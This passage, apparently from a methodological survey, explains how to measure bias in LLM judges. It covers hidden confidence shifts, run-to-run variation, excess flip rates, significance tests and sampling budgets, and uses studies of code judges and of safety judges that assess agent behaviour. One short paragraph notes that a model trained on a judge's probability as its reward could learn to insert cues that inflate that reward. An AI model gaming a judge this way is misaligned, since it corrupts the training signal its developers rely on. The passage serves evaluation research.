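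The study also shows why flips alone are hard to interpret. In one version of the test, the researchers asked six separate questions, about helpfulness, accuracy and so on, and averaged the six probabilities. This lowered the odds of a flip by 21% at a given level of confidence, but it also lowered the models' average confidence from 0.87 to 0.84, which put more items close to the threshold. In the terms of the threshold model, Δ became smaller and f(0) became larger. As a result, cues flipped nearly the same share of verdicts with six questions (11.3%) as with one (10.9%).

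For some uses, a hidden shift in confidence does harm even if no verdict flips. If a developer uses a judge's probability as a reward when training another model, a cue that raises the probability also raises the reward. The model being trained could then learn to produce the cue.

The seven LLM judges returned only text, so the study could not measure their hidden shifts. However, they tended to flip on the same prompts as the typed decision models. Where a typed decision model flipped, a 2026 LLM judge also flipped 27% of the time, compared with 10% on the other prompts. The LLM judges therefore probably have hidden shifts on similar prompts, but the size of those shifts is unknown.

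The evidence is more direct for ordinary models that answer without reasoning. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight typed decision models and five ordinary vision-language models 5,323 tasks involving images, such as spotting factory defects and choosing the better of two generated pictures. They then reordered or relabelled the options, or added irrelevant or misleading text. When the decision stayed the same, the answer probabilities moved by an average of 2.9 to 9.0 percentage points in the typed decision models and 6.1 to 15.8 points in the ordinary models. Many of the tasks are not judging tasks, but the results suggest that hidden shifts also occur outside typed decision models and may be larger in the ordinary models from which developers build them.

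### How far one sentence can move a code judge

Shifts can also be much larger than 0.10. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied judges that compare two pieces of code, one of which passes all its tests. They left the code unchanged but added a sentence about each answer to the prompt, always favouring the answer in position A. For example, one prompt described Assistant A as communicating in a "confident, constructive tone".

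They recorded the token probability when Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open-weight judge, first committed to an answer on one easy and one hard problem. The last column below converts the probabilities into log-odds, assuming A and B together account for nearly all of the probability.

| Problem | Correct answer | Probability without the tone sentence | With it | Verdict | Change in the log-odds of A |
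|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 1.0 for A | 1.0 for A | Stays right | Too small to see |
| Easy | B | 0.977 for B | 0.594 for B | Stays right | +3.4 |
| Hard | A | 0.012 for A | 0.707 for A | Changes from wrong to right | +5.3 |
| Hard | B | 0.562 for A | 0.852 for A | Stays wrong | +1.5 |

The second row shows an even larger hidden shift than the one caused by the fake citation at the start of this section. The judge was right both times, so comparing the two verdicts would not reveal the shift. In the fourth row, the sentence made the judge more confident in a wrong answer, which also left the verdict unchanged. In the third row, the cue improved the verdict, although it gave no better reason to choose A.

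The last column also shows that a threshold model with one Δ per cue is too simple. The same sentence moved the log-odds by 1.5 to 5.3, depending on the problem and the order of the answers. However, these are only two problems, and part of each change may come from what the judge happened to write in that run before committing to an answer.

In the full experiment, which covered 5,352 pairs, the tone sentence generally had a similar effect. The experiment also showed that a cue can make a judge more consistent. When Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-3B to compare two unit tests and then repeated the identical prompt, it gave the same verdict only 50% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. With the tone sentence in the prompt, it gave the same verdict 81% of the time. The sentence had pushed many items away from the threshold, towards A, so fewer verdicts varied between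 runs. In this case, repeating the prompt revealed a change in the judge's confidence without logits.

### Can hidden shifts be measured without logits?

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges what consequences their verdicts would have. In *Context Over Content*, they claim that hidden shifts in confidence cannot be measured without logits. The argument seems to be that a verdict shows only which side of the threshold an item is on, and a hidden shift by definition does not cross the threshold, so no number of verdicts can reveal it.

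This is correct for a single item if the judge answers directly at temperature 0. A thousand identical calls would all return A, both before and after the cue, apart from small variations in the servers' computations. Gupta and colleagues ran two of their three judges at temperature 0.

Even at temperature 0, a researcher can often detect a cue that leaves one item's verdict unchanged by looking at its effect on other items. If the cue moves the log-odds of many items in the same direction, the verdict flips on those that were close to the threshold. However, the researcher can't tell from the flips how large the shift was. Flips on 3% of items could mean a log-odds shift (Δ) of 0.3 with a density near the threshold of 0.1 (the fraction of items per unit of log-odds), or a Δ of 0.6 with a density of 0.05. If no items are near the threshold, no verdicts flip, so it helps to include pairs of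 nearly equal quality in the test set.

The argument fails when the judge samples its verdicts, because a sampled verdict does not simply show which side of the threshold an item is on. A judge with an 88% propensity for A sometimes returns B. If a cue makes B more frequent, the change appears in the verdict counts even though A remains the more likely verdict on every item. With enough items, one verdict per item is sufficient to estimate the average change, though not to identify which items moved.

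Logits often would not solve the problem for judges that reason before giving a verdict, although the argument also assumes they would. As the previous section showed, the verdict token can look equally certain with and without the citation. Verdicts from repeated runs are better evidence for such judges.

### Shifts that cancel out

A serious weakness of the average verdict shift is that opposite shifts cancel out. Suppose a cue lowers the propensity of A from 88% to 85% on half of the items and raises it from 85% to 88% on the other half. The expected verdict shift is then zero, however many items the researcher uses.

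Changes in a model's answers can also cancel out in its overall accuracy. When Li, Wang and colleagues reordered the options, Qwen3.8-27B changed 24% of its answers, but its accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points because it gained almost as many right answers as it lost.

Counting a different outcome often reveals an effect that overall accuracy misses. In the code study, the tone sentence always favoured position A, while the correct answer was in position A for half of the comparisons and in position B for the rest. On code generation problems, the sentence raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy from 61% to 93% when A was correct and lowered it from 44% to 8% when B was correct. Averaged over both positions, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, from 52.6% to 50.5%, but the share of verdicts for A rose from 58% to 92%. It is therefore better to count verdicts for the answer that carries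 the cue, and to report results separately for cues on better and worse answers.

This works only if the researcher knows which way the cue should push. If it attracts the judge on some items and repels it on others for no apparent reason, one verdict per condition is not enough. Two verdicts per condition are, at least in principle. Let d_1 be the change in an item's verdict between one call without the cue and one with it, coded as before with A as 1 and B as 0, and let d_2 be the same for a second, independent pair of calls. The expected value of their product is

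E(d_1 × d_2) = (p′ − p)²

A square cannot be negative, so shifts in opposite directions no longer cancel out when the researcher averages this product over the items.

This is practical only when the shifts are large. If the propensity moves between 95% and 60% on every item, in either direction, about 40 items with four calls each are enough for the average product to exceed twice its standard error. If it moves between 88% and 85%, reaching the same threshold takes well over 100,000 items. If the judge answers directly, a researcher with access to logits could measure the same small shifts with one call per condition on each item.

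## Telling a bias from run-to-run variation

A judge can change its verdict even if the prompt stays the same. If 10% of verdicts change after a researcher adds a fake citation, the citation caused only the changes that would not have happened anyway. The repeat baseline is the share of verdicts that change when the researcher sends the identical prompt again.

### Why identical prompts get different verdicts

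Random sampling explains the variation above temperature 0, but verdicts also vary at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* names three likely causes from earlier work on model serving, but does not test them:

- Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the computer starts from the left, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order.
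- Some models send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts. Which experts process a token can depend on the other requests in the batch.
- A company may spread requests over different types of hardware, which round differently.

Such differences are tiny and change the output only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But a judge that reasons before giving a verdict writes hundreds of tokens, and one changed token can lead to different reasoning and a different verdict.

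Caching can make a judge look steadier than it is, because the company may return a stored answer when the same prompt arrives again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* did not switch caching off and therefore treats its repeat baselines as lower bounds. A researcher can add a random string to each prompt to avoid cached answers, but the string may affect the verdict.

### Why conditions should be interleaved

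The model behind an API can change without notice. If a researcher sends all the original prompts on Monday and all the prompts with a citation on Thursday, they can mistake an update on Wednesday for an effect of the citation.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether rewording a safety policy changes judges' verdicts. When they later repeated part of the experiment, Gemini 3 Flash's baseline, the share of verdicts that change when the same input is run again, had risen from 1.1% to 4.8%. With the reworded policies, between 8% and 9% of its verdicts changed in both runs. Subtracting the old baseline from the new rate would have attributed about 7 percentage points to the rewording instead of about 3. They avoided this mistake by measuring the baseline again in the later run, because the models might have changed.

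Directed comparisons have the same problem. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts in the first round and 24% in the second.

Interleaving the conditions ensures that a model update halfway through the experiment affects them all about equally. For each item, the researcher sends the original prompt, a repeat of it, and the prompt with the cue in random order within a short time. Requesting a fixed model version also helps, but a company can change how it runs a model without changing the version name.

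### How much verdicts vary

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. About a third of the questions got the same verdict all 50 times, while for 28% of the questions, more than 20% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. At temperature 0, the average share of differing verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

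A single call matched the majority answer from the 50 calls 86.6% of the time. On average, it took a majority vote over 11 calls to match that answer 95% of the time. For the more variable half of the questions, a majority vote over 15 calls matched it only 90% of the time.

These numbers probably overstate how much verdicts vary on an identical prompt. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers from call to call, so part of the variation may be position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer would appear to change its verdict half the time. The answers were also close in quality by design, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

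Yagubyan's flip rate also differs from a repeat baseline, because it measures how often a judge's verdicts go against its majority verdict, not how often two runs disagree. If a share m of the verdicts on a question goes against the majority, two calls disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), because either call can give the minority verdict. Ignoring ties, an average m of 13.6% means that between 14% and 24% of verdicts would change from one run to the next, depending on how m varies across questions. Yagubyan's estimate of about 14 changed verdicts in a 100-question benchmark is therefore at the bottom of the range.

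*Pinned and Still Unstable* measured disagreement between two runs directly. Four judges at temperature 0 compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, ten times each. The table combines results for three of these judges with results for GPT-5.6 Sol from Weng and colleagues and for four newer judges from Lukassen and colleagues. Ranges in the table show the results on two sets of questions.

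| Judge | Temperature | Repeat baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Company's default | 1.1–1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 1.1–3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Company's default | 0.4–3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Company's default | 0.8–9.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 4.9–5.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0.13–0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 5.2–9.7% |

The baseline for run-to-run variation depends on the items as well as the judge, so a researcher cannot take it from another study. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 0.8% of its verdicts on mathematics and science questions but 9.3% on ordinary user questions. Caching could also explain part of the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

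Most of the variation comes from a small share of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned the same verdict in all ten runs on about 87% of comparisons. On the rest, two runs of the same comparison disagreed about 40% of the time.

### Flips and directed shifts

Suppose a judge picks answer A with propensity p, and a cue has no effect on it. Two calls disagree if the first returns A and the second B, or the other way round:

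p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If a judge gives one of two possible verdicts on an item with probability p, two independent calls disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, a researcher who called the judge once without the cue and once with it would see 18% of verdicts flip on such items, even though the cue has no effect on the judge. At p = 0.5, half of the verdicts would flip.

The expected value of the verdict shift is the average change in propensity, which is zero if the cue has no effect. Run-to-run variation adds flips in both directions, and on average they cancel out. A researcher who measures this directed shift therefore doesn't need a repeat baseline, but does need a significance test because the shift still has random error. Counting flips without regard to direction does require a repeat baseline, because run-to-run variation raises the count.

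A directed shift is less useful when changes in opposite directions may cancel out. For example, rewording a policy without changing its meaning might make a judge stricter on one item and more lenient on another. In such cases, it makes sense to count the verdicts that flip and subtract the number that flip when the same prompt is rerun.

### The excess

Lukassen and colleagues call the result of this subtraction the excess. The consistency rate (CR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the researcher repeats the original prompt, and RR is the robustness rate from CALM, which measures the same thing with the cue added. The excess is

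E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

The correction can change which judges look better. The typical typed decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests when compared by robustness rate alone, but in only three when compared by the excess. Typed decision models rarely change a verdict by chance, so the correction helps them less.

The excess can understate a bias, because chance can reverse flips that the cue caused. Lukassen and colleagues give the example of a judge that changes 10% of its verdicts by chance and a cue that changes 20%. If the two are independent, then out of 100 verdicts, chance reverses 2 of the 20 flips caused by the cue and flips 8 of the other 80 verdicts. The researcher sees 26 flips, subtracts the baseline of 10 and gets an excess of 16, although the cue's true effect is 20.

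The understatement can be much larger on close calls. If the cue changes the propensity of A from p to p′, the expected excess on one item is the chance of a flip minus the repeat baseline:

p(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p′ − 2p(1 − p) = (p − p′)(2p − 1)

The second factor is near 1 when the judge almost always picks A, but it is zero at p = 0.5 and shrinks the effect in between.

| Propensity of A without the cue | With the cue | Expected flips | Repeat baseline | Excess | Change in propensity |
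|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 60% | 41% | 9.5% | 31.5 points | −35 points |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 | +30 points |
| 70% | 90% | 34% | 42% | −8 points | +20 points |

In the second row, the fake citation from earlier, the excess is close to the true change. In the third row, the cue has a large effect that the excess does not reflect at all. In the last row, the excess is negative because the cue makes the judge more certain, so its verdicts vary less between runs. The excess is never larger than the average change in propensity, so a clearly positive excess is good evidence of an effect. If many items are close calls, an excess near zero is weak evidence against an effect.

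### Reworded safety policies

In Weng and colleagues' experiment, the judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then decided whether the agent's behaviour was safe or unsafe. The researchers reworded the policy in three ways that should not affect the verdict. They changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from") or moved exceptions to the front. Three people checked every rewording and had to agree that it preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and threshold.

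The experiment used up to 500 records per judge at temperature 0. Each judge assessed every record three times with the original policy and once with each rewording. For record i, let F_i be 1 if the rewording changed the verdict and 0 if it did not. Let J_i be the share of the three possible pairs of original runs that disagree, which is 0 if all three match and 2/3 if one differs. The jitter-corrected flip rate is

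(1/n) Σ_i (F_i − J_i)

This is the same excess, but with the baseline averaged over three pairs of runs instead of taken from one pair. The table gives results for all three rewordings together and for moved exceptions alone. The raw flips column shows the corrected rate plus the baseline.

| Judge | Raw flips | Repeat baseline | Corrected flip rate | Corrected rate for moved exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
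| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.9% | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.7% | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the fewest raw flips, but the rewording causes most of them. GPT-5.4 mini has nearly twice as many raw flips, most of which would have happened without the rewording.

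Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. This positive control shows that the policy affects the judges' verdicts, so a low corrected flip rate does not simply mean that the policy has no effect.

The results depend on the policy. With a second policy, GPT-5.4 mini had the highest corrected flip rate (6.1%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest (0.5%), the reverse of what one would expect from the first policy. The results also depend on how the researcher treats missing verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed output for 153 of 735 reworded prompts. Excluding these gives the 7.6% in the table, while counting each as a flip gives 26.6%.

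The paper's overall score is less convincing than its corrected flip rates. GPT-5.6 Sol is labeled "fragile" because 31% of its flips occurred with harmless rewordings on records that were clear according to human labels. But rewording caused no flips beyond the baseline, and the score does not subtract that baseline from the 31%, even though a judge that varied only by chance would also produce such flips.

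The corrected rates may also be slightly too low. Weng and colleagues use the majority verdict of the three original runs as a record's reference, and they seem to have counted flips against this majority. Suppose a judge calls a record "unsafe" in 90% of runs and the rewording has no effect. Two single runs then differ 18% of the time, but a single run differs from the majority of three only 12% of the time, so the corrected rate would be −6 points instead of zero. This could explain some of the study's negative results.

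### Testing a directed shift

McNemar's test is the usual test for a directed shift in paired verdicts. It ignores the items whose verdict stayed the same and compares the number of flips in each direction. If the cue has no effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

Weng and colleagues ran an exact version of this test after adding irrelevant notes to the policy, such as a version number and a review date. Most of the verdicts that flipped went from safe to unsafe. The p-values below are calculated from their counts.

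| Judge | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 16 | 5 | 0.027 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 | 1 | 0.021 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 2 | 1.0 |

The test needs the same number of calls with and without the cue. Comparing a single verdict with the majority of three can create an imbalance even when the cue has no effect. For a judge that picks A 90% of the time with or without the cue, 9.7% of verdicts would change from A to B and only 2.5% from B to A. If Weng and colleagues compared the verdicts with a majority here too, the p-values are only approximate.

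### Several prompts per item

McNemar's test also assumes that the flips are independent. That assumption fails if a researcher tests several versions of a cue on the same item. Lukassen and colleagues, for example, paired each of 439 items with 12 identity notes, one at a time, for a total of 5,268 prompts. If one note flips the verdict on a close call, another note probably will too, so the prompts contain less information than 5,268 separate items would.

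One solution is a permutation test within items. If the cue has no effect, a prompt with the cue is equivalent to another repetition of the original. An item with 12 notes has 13 verdicts to compare with the first one, 12 from prompts with a note and one from the plain repetition. The computer labels one of the 13 at random as the repetition, does the same for every item and recalculates the excess. Lukassen and colleagues did this 10,000 times per test. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose excess was at least as far from zero as the real one, with 1 added to both the number of such shuffles and the total so that the p-value is never zero. The shuffling is valid only if the cue is the only difference between the prompts, which is another reason to interleave them.

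Like the excess, this test can miss a cue that moves close calls from 50% to 80%, because the number of flips stays the same on average. If the cue has a direction, the researcher can shuffle the verdicts in the same way but calculate the directed shift instead.

A clustered bootstrap shows how precise an estimate is. It draws items at random with replacement, keeps all of each item's verdicts together and recalculates the estimate, typically 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these estimates form a confidence interval. Weng and colleagues used a version that adjusts the endpoints. Drawing individual verdicts rather than whole items would make the interval too narrow. If the 12 results for an item have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3 times as large as for independent results, so the 5,268 prompts give about as much precision as 1,200 independent ones.

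### Many judges and many cues

A researcher who runs many tests will find some apparent biases by chance. Testing eight judges on 11 cues takes 88 tests. If none of the cues had any effect, about four tests would still have a p-value below 0.05.

Lukassen and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest k for which

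p_(k) ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

where p_(k) is the k-th smallest p-value. The k tests with the smallest p-values count as significant. For the irrelevant notes above, m is 4, and the third smallest p-value, 0.027, is below 3/4 × 0.05 = 0.0375. All three imbalances therefore remain significant. A Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/4 = 0.0125, would reject all three. It is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false finding.

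The correction for multiple comparisons must cover every test the researcher ran. If a researcher tries 20 cues and reports only the one with a p-value of 0.03, the correction is meaningless.

### Why an added sentence needs a neutral control

Besides introducing new content, adding a sentence to a prompt makes the prompt longer, separates the answers from the instructions and draws attention to one of the assistants. A repeat baseline does not capture these effects because the repeated prompt has no extra sentence.

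In the typed decision model study, notes saying, for example, that an assistant identifies as Black or female changed about 3 verdicts per 100 beyond the baseline for the typical model. A note calling an assistant a software engineer changed about 4 per 100. The effect came from adding a note, and there was no sign that the named identity mattered. Without the software engineer note for comparison, the identity result might have suggested prejudice.

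A good control resembles the cue in length, position and format, and concerns the same answer. For a fake citation, the control could be a remark in parentheses that mentions no source. The researcher then compares the cue directly with the control, using the same paired tests as before. Using several controls is safer, because harmless text can also push a judge's verdicts in one direction. The seemingly neutral version numbers and review dates in Weng and colleagues' experiment pushed three judges towards "unsafe".

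### What a non-significant result means

A p-value above 0.05 can mean that the cue has little effect, or that the experiment was too small or the judge too noisy to reveal a larger one. To tell these apart, the researcher has to decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter. Lukassen and colleagues used 5 extra flips per 100 prompts, and compared this threshold with the 95% confidence interval for the number of extra flips. If the whole interval is above 5, they call the result a bias. If the whole interval is below 5, they conclude that there is no bias of that size. Otherwise, the result is unclear.

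Applying this rule to some of Weng and colleagues' results shows how it differs from a significance test:

| Judge and rewording | Excess | 95% interval | Significantly above zero? | Result with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, sentence structure | 10.6 | 6.4 to 14.7 | Yes | Bias |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, moved exceptions | 9.1 | 3.2 to 14.6 | Yes | Unclear |
| GPT-5.4 mini, moved exceptions | 2.7 | −0.3 to 5.7 | No | Unclear |
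| GPT-5.4 mini, synonyms | −0.6 | −2.8 to 1.7 | No | No bias of 5 points or more |

Neither of the last two results is significant, but only the synonym result is evidence against a sizeable excess of flips. The result for moved exceptions is compatible with both no effect and nearly 6 extra flips per 100.

The margin is a judgment call. Five flips per 100 may be harmless if one model beats another by 20 points, but not if the two are nearly tied.

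Treating a non-significant result as proof that a judge is unbiased favors noisy judges the most. The typed decision model Solar Decide had the fewest confirmed biases of the eight judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested. It also changed about one in ten verdicts on user questions when they repeated the prompt, which made its confidence intervals so wide that seven of its 12 tests were unclear. Even a narrow interval below the margin rules out only a large excess in flips. If the verdict is close on many items, ruling out a large change in propensity requires the directed shift or repeated calls on each item.

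## Estimating confidence by asking the same question many times

The most direct way to estimate a judge's verdict propensity is to send it the same prompt many times and count the verdicts. If the judge picks A in x of m runs, the estimate is p̂ = x/m, and its standard error is approximately

√(p̂(1 − p̂) / m)

This formula works badly for small numbers of runs. If the judge picks A in 8 of 10 runs, the standard error is 13 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) extends from 55% to an impossible 105%. If the judge picks A all ten times, the standard error is zero, as if ten runs had proved that it never picks B. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

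[p̂ + z²/(2m) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m)

| Runs in which the judge picked A | Estimated propensity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72–100% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89–98% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96–100% |

Ten identical verdicts are weak evidence that a judge is certain. A judge that chooses A with 95% probability on each call will return A on all ten calls about 60% of the time.

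The researcher should decide in advance which verdict to count. If the judge is equally likely to pick A or B, the share of the more common verdict averages 69% over five runs and 62% over ten, so a judge with no preference appears to have a mild one. The exact match rate that Bouchard and Chauhan describe for question answering avoids this by taking one original answer and counting how many further answers match it.

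The runs also have to be independent, so each one needs a new conversation. Earlier verdicts in the same conversation may influence later ones.

### The cost of measuring one item

To detect a change in propensity from p₀ to p₁ on a single item, a researcher needs about

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

runs without the cue and the same number with it. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size.

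| Propensity without the cue | With the cue | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | about 20 |
| 95% | 90% | about 430 |
| 55% | 50% | about 1,560 |
| 88% | 85% | about 2,030 |
| 99.9% | 99% | about 1,060 |

The formula is an approximation, and an exact test needs slightly more runs.

Without token probabilities, a researcher needs many more runs to detect a change in the odds of a rare verdict. The fake citation in the first row moves the log-odds by 2.5 and the cue in the last row moves them by 2.3, but the cue's effect takes about 50 times as many runs to detect because the judge so rarely returns B. In 1,060 runs, it returns B about once without the cue and 11 times with it.

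GPT-6 Astra costs about $12 per 1,000 verdicts, so the second row costs about $10 per item. That is affordable for a few important items but not for a whole benchmark.

### Averaging over many items

A researcher who wants to know whether a cue affects a judge in general doesn't need a precise estimate for each item. With N items and m runs per item in each condition, they can calculate how much the share of A verdicts changes on each item and average these changes. The variance of that average is

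(1/N) × [V + (S₀ + S₁)/m]

V is the variance of the true shifts across items. S₀ is the average of p₀(1 − p₀) over the items, and S₁ is the average of p₁(1 − p₁). These two terms measure run-to-run variation.

Suppose there are 150 items, S₀ and S₁ are both 0.1, and V is small enough to ignore. The standard error is then 3.7 points with one run per condition and 1.3 points with eight. With 80% power, the smallest average shift the experiment can detect is about 10 points with one run and 3.6 points with eight. Eight runs are still too few to measure the change in a single item precisely, since the standard error of that change is about 16 points for a typical item.

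The researcher can divide the standard deviation of the 150 changes by √150. The result includes both V and the run-to-run variation. Miller warns against pooling all the runs as if they were independent observations.

V belongs in the formula only if the researcher wants to generalize from these 150 items to others like them.

Estimating V requires a correction, because random variation between runs makes the items' shifts look more different than they are. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, demonstrate a similar problem when measuring how much verdicts vary between prompts. They labelled identical prompts as different, so the true variation between prompts was zero, and called a Qwen judge twice for each prompt and answer order. The uncorrected estimate was 0.041, on a scale where 0.05 would be a substantial effect for this judge. Their correction,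 which uses agreement between separate calls, reduced the estimate to −0.005.

### More items or more runs

More runs reduce only the run-to-run part of the variance, while more items reduce both parts. The table compares four designs, again with S₀ and S₁ at 0.1. The last column uses an assumed standard deviation of 15 points for the true shifts, so V is 0.0225.

| Items | Runs per condition | Total verdicts | Standard error if the shift is the same on every item | Standard error if shifts vary |
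|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 300 | 3.7 points | 3.9 points |
| 150 | 8 | 2,400 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 150 | 50 | 15,000 | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,200 | 1 | 2,400 | 1.3 points | 1.4 points |

Judging 1,200 items once each takes as many verdicts as judging 150 items eight times each, and is at least as good. If shifts vary, it is almost as good as judging 150 items 50 times each, at less than a sixth of the cost. So if suitable items are free, a researcher who wants an average should add items before repeating any.

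*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports the same advantage in a simulation with a fixed budget of API calls. Asking about every item three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used a pilot study to decide what to add next. That plan added items first, because differences between items accounted for 80% of the variance, and added new prompt wordings once the items ran out.

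But good items are often expensive. A person may have to write the question, check both answers and make sure that the cue doesn't change their quality. Suppose preparing an item costs as much as c pairs of calls, where a pair is one call with the cue and one without. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

m = √(c × (S₀ + S₁) / V)

With the numbers above, the best m is about 3 if an item costs as much as one pair of calls, and about 13 if it costs as much as 20 pairs.

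Repeating runs is also worthwhile when the set of items is fixed, as in a standard benchmark. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that run-to-run variation usually contributed more to the uncertainty about the difference between two models than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing the models question by question and averaging over runs reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The result probably also applies to tests of a cue, although the models in the study were answering questions rather than judging answers. Such a test compares a judge with itself on the same items, so the difference should vary even less from item to item.

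Adding items or runs cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds a term to the variance that does not depend on the number of items.

### Spending more runs on uncertain items

The number of runs can vary between items. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) allocates calls among answers to minimise the largest error in their average scores. The best allocation gives each answer calls in proportion to the variance of its scores. Since these variances are unknown in advance, the method starts with a few calls for every answer, then repeatedly chooses the answer whose average is least certain. In the paper's experiments, it needed almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternative to reach the same largest error.

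For an average over a fixed set of items, the number of calls for each item should instead be proportional to its standard deviation. An item with a propensity of 50% has about 25 times the variance and five times the standard deviation of an item at 99%. It should therefore get about 25 times as many calls if the goal is to limit the largest error, but only about five times as many if the goal is a precise average.

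Yagubyan recommends a simpler plan of running the judge 5 to 10 times on every item and then 20 to 50 times on the borderline ones. This suits judges whose verdicts vary mainly on some of the items. In Yagubyan's data, 14 of the 29 questions averaged 2.9% minority verdicts, and the other 15 averaged 23.6%.

Reusing the screening runs as the baseline can bias the estimated shift. Suppose the judge has a 95% chance of choosing A on an item and happens to choose A in all ten screening runs. The next ten runs will contain 9.5 A verdicts on average even if the cue has no effect, so the judge will seem to have moved by 5 percentage points. Researchers can avoid this bias by using one set of runs to choose or group the items and a separate set to measure the shift.

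### Ten runs per item in AMEL

In *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) used repeated sampling to test whether a judge's earlier verdicts in a conversation affect its next one. Companies sometimes have a judge evaluate many items in one conversation to save tokens, so it may have rejected ten pieces of code before it evaluates the eleventh.

The experiment covered 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and several small open-weight models, and used 84,088 API calls. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about code ("Is this code production-ready?"), forum comments and meals, with 21 test items in each area. Each model judged every item both in a new conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or half of each. Temkit ran most combinations ten times at temperature 1.

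The bias score is the change in the share of one verdict compared with the new conversation. That verdict is "yes" after mostly "yes" answers and "no" after the other two histories. The average score was −0.054, which Temkit summarises as history moving the probability of "no" by about five percentage points.

Temkit describes this as a shift towards "no", but the formula implies the opposite:

| Earlier answers | Average bias score | Change in the share of "no" |
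|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | −11.3 points |
| Half "no", half "yes" | −0.101 | −10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | −5.3 points |

Earlier verdicts seem to have made the judges more lenient, even when most of those verdicts were rejections. "No" became less common after all three histories, by about 9 points on average. The average score is closer to zero because a positive score in the last row also means fewer "no" verdicts. Token probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.2 3B also suggest greater leniency. On the code questions, their probabilities of "yes" were 13% and 14% in a new conversation and rose in every condition with a history.

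A history of 5 earlier answers had about the same effect as one of 50, but the content of the history mattered. When Temkit replaced 50 balanced judgments with simple factual questions, the shift on code items fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama.

The effect was larger on items where the judge was already uncertain. The average bias score was −0.135 when at least two of the ten baseline verdicts differed from the rest, compared with −0.041 when all ten agreed. Dividing these averages by their standard deviations gives effect sizes of −0.36 and −0.15. The threshold model predicts such a difference even if history shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every item.

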